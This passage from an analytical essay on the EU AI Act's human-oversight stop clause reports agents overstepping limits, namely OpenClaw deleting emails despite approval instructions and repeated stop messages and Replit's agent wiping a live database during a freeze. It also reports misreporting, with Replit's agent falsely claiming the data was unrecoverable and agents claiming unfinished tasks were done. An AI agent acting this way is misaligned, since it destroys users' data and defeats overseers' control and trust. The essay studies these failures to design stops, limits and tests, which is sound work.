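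Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to its host computer. She had noticed the problem by her first message and decided to stop the agent by her second, so most of the delay came from getting it to stop. An agent taking 4 actions per second would have taken about 720 in those three minutes.

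OpenClaw had a stop command. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply telling Yue that "stop" alone would have aborted the run, and notes that she tried only variations on it. Soon afterwards, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026), the developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the accepted phrases. They kept the rule that the phrase must be the whole message, presumably so that a request like "stop the newsletters" doesn't shut the agent down. A frightened user is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a typed command that depends on it is a poor substitute for a button.

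The evidence for this case is mostly Yue's own account. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) repeat it, while PC Gamer's writer raises the possibility that it isn't real. The new stop phrases match two of her messages almost exactly, which suggests the developers at least took her account seriously.

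The second case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent said the deletion took seconds. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

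Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company's response included changes that don't require a person to react faster: automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted both the database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. The formula does not help here, because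 stopping the agent before its second action would have been too late.

These agents were probably not high-risk systems, since Annex III does not list tidying an inbox or writing software. But a high-risk agent could easily have the same weaknesses.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The broadest evidence on stopping is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used the May 2026 version, which had 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez developed a set of questions on 80 of them, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements under a fixed procedure and excluded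 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A stop in this study has to interrupt the system's operation, so withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count. A stop can be slow, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs that acted in real time. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

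Perez classed 120 of the incidents as agentic. Something stopped the system in 32% of them, compared with 18% of incidents involving systems that weren't agentic at all. In 35 of the agentic incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. The missing element was technical in 30 of these and legal in the other 5. Across all the incidents, legal gaps were four times as common as technical ones.

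The figures also imply that human overseers more often failed to use a stop than lacked one. If 32% of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop, about 82 did not. Perez found no incident that would have been impossible to stop, so subtracting the 35 with no stop in place leaves about 47 in which somebody could have stopped the system and nobody did. Building a stop control would not have been enough in those cases, though the totals don't show whether people noticed too late or noticed and did nothing.

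These numbers don't apply directly to office software such as the recruitment agent, which is far from a typical case. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm.

The classifications are also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on the feasibility of a stop in only about 60%. Their agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed the classification of five. Judgements of a system's autonomy were among the least reliable, and every figure for agentic systems depends on them.

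Finally, people report incidents because something went wrong. If an overseer stops an agent after three bad emails and apologises to the recipients, the case is unlikely to end up in an incident database. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems in general, though nobody knows by how much.

### Setting limits in advance

If people are too slow to stop a fast agent, they could do more of the oversight before it starts. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They argue that reacting to an agent's behaviour fails because checking each action removes the autonomy that makes the agent useful, and checking overall patterns catches some harms only after they have happened.

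In Baum and colleagues' proposal, the person responsible for the agent first writes a "normative agenda", a set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for calling in a human. The agent plans and acts within this agenda. After the run, or when one of the conditions is met, the person inspects the logs and revises the agenda for the next run. The proposal is based partly on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns. As automation increases, the supervisor does more of the useful work before a run, by planning and instructing, and after it, by learning.

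They also explain why delegating to an agent differs from delegating to an employee. A manager can rely on an employee's training and knowledge of the organisation, and can clear up misunderstandings by talking. An agent may have none of that background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. The person therefore has to spell out things a new recruiter would learn in the first week, such as not sending rejections on Christmas Eve.

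For the recruitment agent, an agenda might include these limits:

- The agent may send at most 10 rejections before a recruiter reviews them.
- It may write only to people who have applied for the job.
- It pauses and alerts the recruiter if it rejects more than 15 applicants in a row.

The first limit works however slowly the recruiter reacts. If M is the most actions the agent may take before a review, the number that get through is the smaller of M and r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃). With M = 10, a recruiter who takes an hour to notice a problem still has only 10 rejections to correct. For actions like deleting a database, M should be zero, so that a person approves each one first.

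Limits like these are useful only if the agent can't ignore them. Yue had told OpenClaw in advance to wait for her approval, and Lemkin had a freeze in place, but neither limit stopped the agent. Baum and colleagues list compliance among the ways anticipatory oversight can fail, along with specification, translation and inspection. The safest place for a limit is therefore the control layer, where the model can't lose or reinterpret it.

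Automatic triggers also produce false alarms. An agent that takes 4 actions per second takes 14,400 per hour. If the trigger wrongly fires on one action in 10,000, it interrupts the agent once or twice an hour, which a recruiter could probably live with. At one in 1,000, there are about 14 false alarms an hour. Checking each for five minutes would take longer than the work itself, so the recruiter would soon start dismissing them unread.

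### Is this still the intervention Article 14 describes?

Anticipatory oversight faces a serious legal objection. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, and the stop clause gives the overseer the ability to intervene or interrupt. Someone who only writes rules before the agent runs has neither overseen it in use nor interrupted it, because software carries out any halt those rules trigger.

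Article 14(2) strengthens the objection, because under it human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain despite the provider's other safeguards. Spending limits and blocked addresses seem to be among those safeguards. If they also counted as human oversight, a provider could count the same safeguard twice and leave nobody able to deal with the risks it missed. Limits set in advance will miss some risks, because they cover only the failures that someone thought of.

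Baum and colleagues answer that their proposal is still human oversight of a running system and is arguably in line with Article 14. The person sets the agenda for each run, inspects the results and revises the agenda, so oversight lasts as long as the organisation uses the agent. They also intend the proposal to extend real-time intervention, and the agenda specifies when a person has to step in. Article 14(3) partly supports them, since it expressly allows oversight measures that the provider builds in before sale.

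This answer is more convincing if the recruiter chooses the limits and can change them during the day, which can fairly be called oversight of a system in use. It is much less convincing if the provider sets the limits before supplying the system and the recruiter never sees them. In either case, the stop clause requires a control that the overseer can use, and advance limits can't replace it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely independently of people. That is a reason to change the law, but not to interpret it as if it didn't require the control. The draft standard's clause on the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention may eventually clarify how advance limits and the stop control fit together.

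The objection is much weaker if the trigger only pauses the agent and a person decides what happens next. In the opening calculation, the recruiter spends 25 of the 27 seconds noticing the problem and deciding what to do, while the agent keeps working. If a trigger pauses the agent first, it does nothing during those 25 seconds, so it takes about ten actions instead of 108, and the recruiter can take as long as needed to decide. For problems that no trigger was set up to detect, the recruiter still has to rely on the ordinary stop control, with all its delays.

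## Can providers of agents comply?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's provider can meet the stop clause at all, partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind.

### Is a safe halt feasible?

Gardhouse and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They argue that irreversible actions may leave no safe state to return to, and that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. They also doubt that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, partly because model developers don't have to tell providers enough about how their models behave.

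The argument about triggers applies to automatic switches. A recruiter who presses a stop button doesn't need a list of triggering events, though they must still notice that something is wrong. Missing information about the model also hinders noticing a problem more than it hinders stopping the agent. To halt the recruitment agent and account for its actions, the provider needs a reliable record of the agent's tool calls, which it can keep without knowing why the model made them. The argument about irreversible actions is harder to answer, at least if the clause requires someone to undo the harm.

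Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market. Drift is a change in an agent's behavior after the provider has assessed it. They see no problem with an agent that chooses tools from a documented list, if the provider foresaw and tested those choices. An agent that keeps training its model on customers' data may need a new assessment. The hardest case is an agent that finds new uses for its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually changes how it works.

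A provider can only test the stop on the agent it has now, so the tests may not cover how the agent behaves after it drifts. Suppose the recruitment agent remembers recruiters' corrections from one hiring round to the next, and after six months it starts contacting referees before it books interviews. The original stop tests never interrupted a reference check, so the provider no longer knows what state a stop will leave things in.

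The problem is limited to "untraceable" drift, so a provider could comply by tracing how its agent's behaviour changes. Nannini and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the provider keep dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set threshold. They concede that there are hardly any validated methods for measuring the behaviour of several agents working together. A provider that can't measure drift could still prevent some of it, for instance by clearing the agent's memory after each hiring round.

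They also recommend confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust. But if the retailer can switch off confirmation for rejections, a safe halt with confirmation on shows little about whether the agent halts safely with it off. The provider should either test the agent at the loosest setting or not offer that setting.

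Perez attributes the problem to a gap in the law. Whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which of the six sites is stopped and what is preserved at each step, and none of the instruments he surveyed specifies either. The closest to a rule on preservation is in China, where since July 2026 providers of human-like AI services have had to store the records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data when an authority orders a stop.

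A gap in the law leaves the provider to choose the order of the shutdown steps, but it doesn't make compliance impossible. The provider might block new tool calls, wait a few seconds for outstanding replies, save the log, and only then end the program and withdraw its credentials. The provider bears the risk that an authority will later disagree with that choice.

### The case for a narrower agent

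The strongest argument that providers can comply is that they decide what the agent is for and which tools it has. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the intended purpose, so a provider that sells an agent for three tasks mainly has to work out how it can halt safely during those tasks and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The choice of tools matters even more, because an agent can change other systems only through its tools. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, since the model may not follow the instruction. A connection with no delete function prevents deletion whatever the model does. In their example, an agent that summarises a user's emails needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

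An agent with a short, fixed list of tools is more like a factory machine, with few enough hazards for the provider to check each one. The fixed list also reduces drift, because the agent keeps choosing among actions the provider has already tested.

For example, the provider of the recruitment agent could remove the tools that send emails and test invitations, and make the agent save drafts and proposed changes for a recruiter to approve. In the 27-second example, the agent would have produced 60 proposed status changes, 40 draft rejections and 8 draft invitations. No applicant would have heard anything, and the recruiter could delete the drafts.

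Employers could still find this product useful. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a checklist for recruitment systems built around another company's language model. The system they consider reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final decision. They treat it as a stress test for compliance because the provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. But the halt requirement should be one of the easier ones to meet, because the system only produces a shortlist.

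Tools can do more than their names suggest, which makes compliance harder. An agent with no email tool but with permission to create calendar invitations could write a rejection in an invitation's description, and the calendar would send it to the applicant. The provider therefore also has to restrict what the agent can enter into each tool. The calendar tool, for example, could accept only a date, a time and a room.

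Approvals also take time. Nannini and colleagues suggest that when one action is waiting for approval, the software should hold back only the actions that depend on it. The agent could keep reading CVs while a rejection waits, though the recruiter would still have as many rejections to approve.

A more basic objection is that the argument works for narrow agents but barely addresses the general-purpose agents that many firms want to sell. This seems right, and those firms' realistic option is to exclude high-risk uses. That has a commercial cost, but product safety law often keeps some designs off the market while allowing others.

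### Verdicts for four kinds of agent

The table shows whether a provider could comply under each reading of the clause. It assumes that the stop works from outside the model.

| What the agent can do | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read and report | Yes | Yes, if it labels partial results | Usually |
| Take reversible actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reversal comes before anyone relies on the change |
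| Take compensable actions | Yes | Yes, if the provider can find out the outcomes | Only if partial repair counts |
| Take irreversible actions | Yes | Only with a hold or approval before seriously harmful actions | No, once it has done harm |

Every agent complies under the narrow reading because refusing new tool calls is enough, even if the agent has just deleted a company's only copy of its records.

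Stopping a read-only agent can still mislead people. If it is stopped after ranking 80 of 200 applicants, the ranking looks like a finished shortlist unless the software labels it as incomplete. On the broad reading, most harm would come from people acting on the agent's output, and they can usually correct their decisions. The main exception is confidentiality, because the agent may have sent what it read to the company that runs the model, and deleting that company's copy wouldn't undo the disclosure.

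An agent that takes reversible actions might update applicants' statuses in a database that keeps the old values. After a stop, the provider can satisfy the middle reading by repairing any half-finished change, and the broad reading by also restoring the other statuses the agent changed. But restoring a status no longer satisfies the broad reading once an applicant has seen a rejection online and acted on it, so the provider would have to reverse changes quickly or hide them from applicants until someone approves them.

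For compensable actions, such as booking interviews, compliance under the middle reading depends on whether other companies let the provider look up its requests. If they don't, the provider would have to argue that unexplained requests are rare enough to be an acceptable risk. Under the broad reading, compliance depends on whether partial repair is enough, which no court has decided.

Irreversible actions are the hardest case on the middle reading. Suppose an agent is sending an applicant's medical file to the wrong employer when someone stops it. A log can account for the action by recording that the file arrived, but it would be odd to call the result safe. If the software holds the file before sending it or waits for a person's approval, stopping the agent can prevent the disclosure.

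Nannini and colleagues similarly read "appropriate and proportionate" as requiring approval in advance only where the provider's risk assessment finds that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. An agent could therefore send a harmless reminder without asking. On the broad reading, stopping the agent cannot make up for an irreversible harm, so the provider would have to prevent every such harm.

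Most agents have tools that differ in how reversible their actions are, and whether the provider can comply depends on the least reversible tool. Removing a single tool can therefore change the answer. For example, the recruitment agent mostly takes compensable actions, but the version that only saves drafts takes reversible ones.

### What a provider could show an assessor

The provider's own staff will usually assess a recruitment agent, though a customer or an authority may ask for the evidence later. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe them. According to Perez, the only technical measures these provisions name are those that help people interpret the system's output. The provider therefore has to decide what counts as good evidence of a safe stop.

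Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list checks that an assessor could run and divide them into controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests of how the system behaves. Their seven checks for human oversight are all controls. They include confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that tamper-evident logs record what the system does. The tests come under robustness, and one of them deliberately causes faults in conditions close to real use. A stop mechanism needs such tests too, because even a well-documented one may fail when a calendar service is slow to respond.

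The provider could start by defining a safe state for each task. An agent that books interviews might be in a safe state when every slot is either free or booked with both sides informed, and the overseer has a list of any exceptions. An assessor can check this definition against the calendar.

Next comes a list of the agent's tools and how each one handles cancellation. For the recruitment agent, it might look like this, with invented entries:

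| Tool | Can the overseer cancel a request already sent? | How the provider learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read a CV | No need | No need |
| Change a status | No, but the database keeps the old value | Looks up the record |
| Book an interview | Only until the calendar accepts it | Looks up the request's key |
| Send an email | Yes, for 60 seconds | Checks the outgoing queue |

The provider then has to test the stop. It could interrupt the agent at 300 random moments and compare the log with the database, calendar and mail queue each time. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers found deployed agents claiming to have finished tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

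For each test, the provider should record how many actions remain unaccounted for and how long the agent kept acting after someone pressed the button. Measuring this delay has some precedent. Perez notes that Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere.

The number of tests determines how much the provider can claim. If none of n independent tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

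1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 successful stops, the provider can claim a failure rate below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. Software can run these tests without a person watching, so even 3,000 may be affordable.

Tests that stop the agent at random times can miss short but dangerous moments. Suppose the benefits agent takes 20 seconds per family, and 0.2 seconds pass between cancelling the old payment and creating the new one. A random stop falls into that gap 1% of the time, or about three times in 300 tests. The provider should therefore also deliberately stop the agent between each pair of steps.

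Testing the overseer is more expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which might only confirm that a stop button exists, with studies that record whether people monitoring a system for a set time notice errors and intervene. The provider could ask 20 recruiters to supervise the agent for two hours each. During each session, it could give the agent the wrong job description and measure how long the recruiter takes to stop it.

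Such studies require expertise in experiments with people, and the results may not carry over to other workplaces. The paper suggests combining the two approaches, for example by adding a study where a checklist gives no clear answer. For a stop control, it seems sensible to test the software after every update and to test the overseers whenever their task or screen changes significantly.

The instructions for overseers should explain when to use the stop, what to check afterwards and who may restart the agent. They should also include the measured times. If a retailer knows that recruiters typically need five minutes to notice a mistake, it can decide whether to slow the agent down.

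Punzi and colleagues warn that a provider may be unable to collect the evidence it needs if it lacks information from the model's developer. Stop tests largely avoid this problem because the provider can run them without knowing how the model works. The provider should repeat them whenever the developer changes the model, since a new version may divide the task into different steps.

### A button on paper and a person to blame

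An agent could pass every documentary check and still have a stop button that nobody can realistically press in time. If a hiring agent then rejected the wrong applicants, the employer could blame the recruiter who was supposed to be watching it. Perez cites the term "liability sponge", from Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang's work on automated aviation, for a person who absorbs the blame without having control.

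The concern is worth taking seriously. Perez also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, in which Green concluded that the policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform. Even people with training and clear rules may not use a stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

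One reply is that such a button breaches the Act. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just a human presence, so the overseer must be systematically prepared and genuinely able to intervene. This reading is convincing, but providers usually assess their own compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company justifies it afterwards.

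Even if a provider builds in safeguards, the deployer might not use them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers must assign competent overseers but don't have to implement the provider's oversight measures. This may be a little too pessimistic. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources for implementing the provider's oversight measures. That freedom would make little sense if they could ignore the measures. Still, it would be better if the Act stated the duty directly.

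Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets an agent's limits in advance responsible for what it does, even if that person wasn't at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. This is a moral argument, not a description of the Act, and it works only if the person has real authority over the limits. A junior recruiter whose manager tells them to write the limits and still process 200 applications a day lacks that authority but is still easy to blame.

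Published stop times could give overseers more practical protection. If the provider's own tests show that the agent takes about 100 unwanted actions before a trained recruiter can stop it, those actions are a predictable result of the design. An employer that bought the agent knowing this would find it hard to blame the recruiter for being slow. The Act's fines also apply to organisations as providers or deployers, not to the employee at the screen, though the employee could still lose their job.

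Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, customers have to rely largely on contracts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that, for now, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A retailer could, for example, require the provider to pay a fixed sum whenever a stop fails. The paper stresses that it matters how much of that sum a court will enforce, because a payment the court would reduce gives the customer little assurance.

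### Who enforces the clause, and what does a breach cost?

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the clause in most cases, but the AI Office will enforce it for most agents whose provider also developed the underlying model. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code. They can also obtain samples of a product to inspect. An authority could therefore run the recruitment agent on invented applications, press stop and check what the agent leaves behind, which would reveal more than the documentation.

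It is less clear how often they will do this. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, slightly below its target of 140, and they have many other responsibilities. People who can evaluate agents are scarce. Many investigations will probably begin with a complaint or an incident.

Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, which can be hard to establish when the model, the tools and the customer's settings all contributed. Providers must also investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to report their findings.

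Under Article 99, as adopted in 2024, a provider that fails to meet Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €120,000. The amount depends on factors such as how serious the breach was and whether the company was negligent.

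Deployers face the same maximum for breaching their duties under Article 26. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the limit is again the lower of the two. This fine could apply to a provider that submits invented results for its stop tests.

The Act doesn't give a wrongly rejected applicant a right to sue. They can complain to an authority or sue under other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, but the provider or the retailer will usually hold the evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted court procedure to this kind of problem. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement.

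For a small provider, losing access to the market may be worse than the fine. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, the authority must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. According to Perez, if the company doesn't act, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system, and if the EU-level review finds that measure justified, every other member state must take restrictive measures too.
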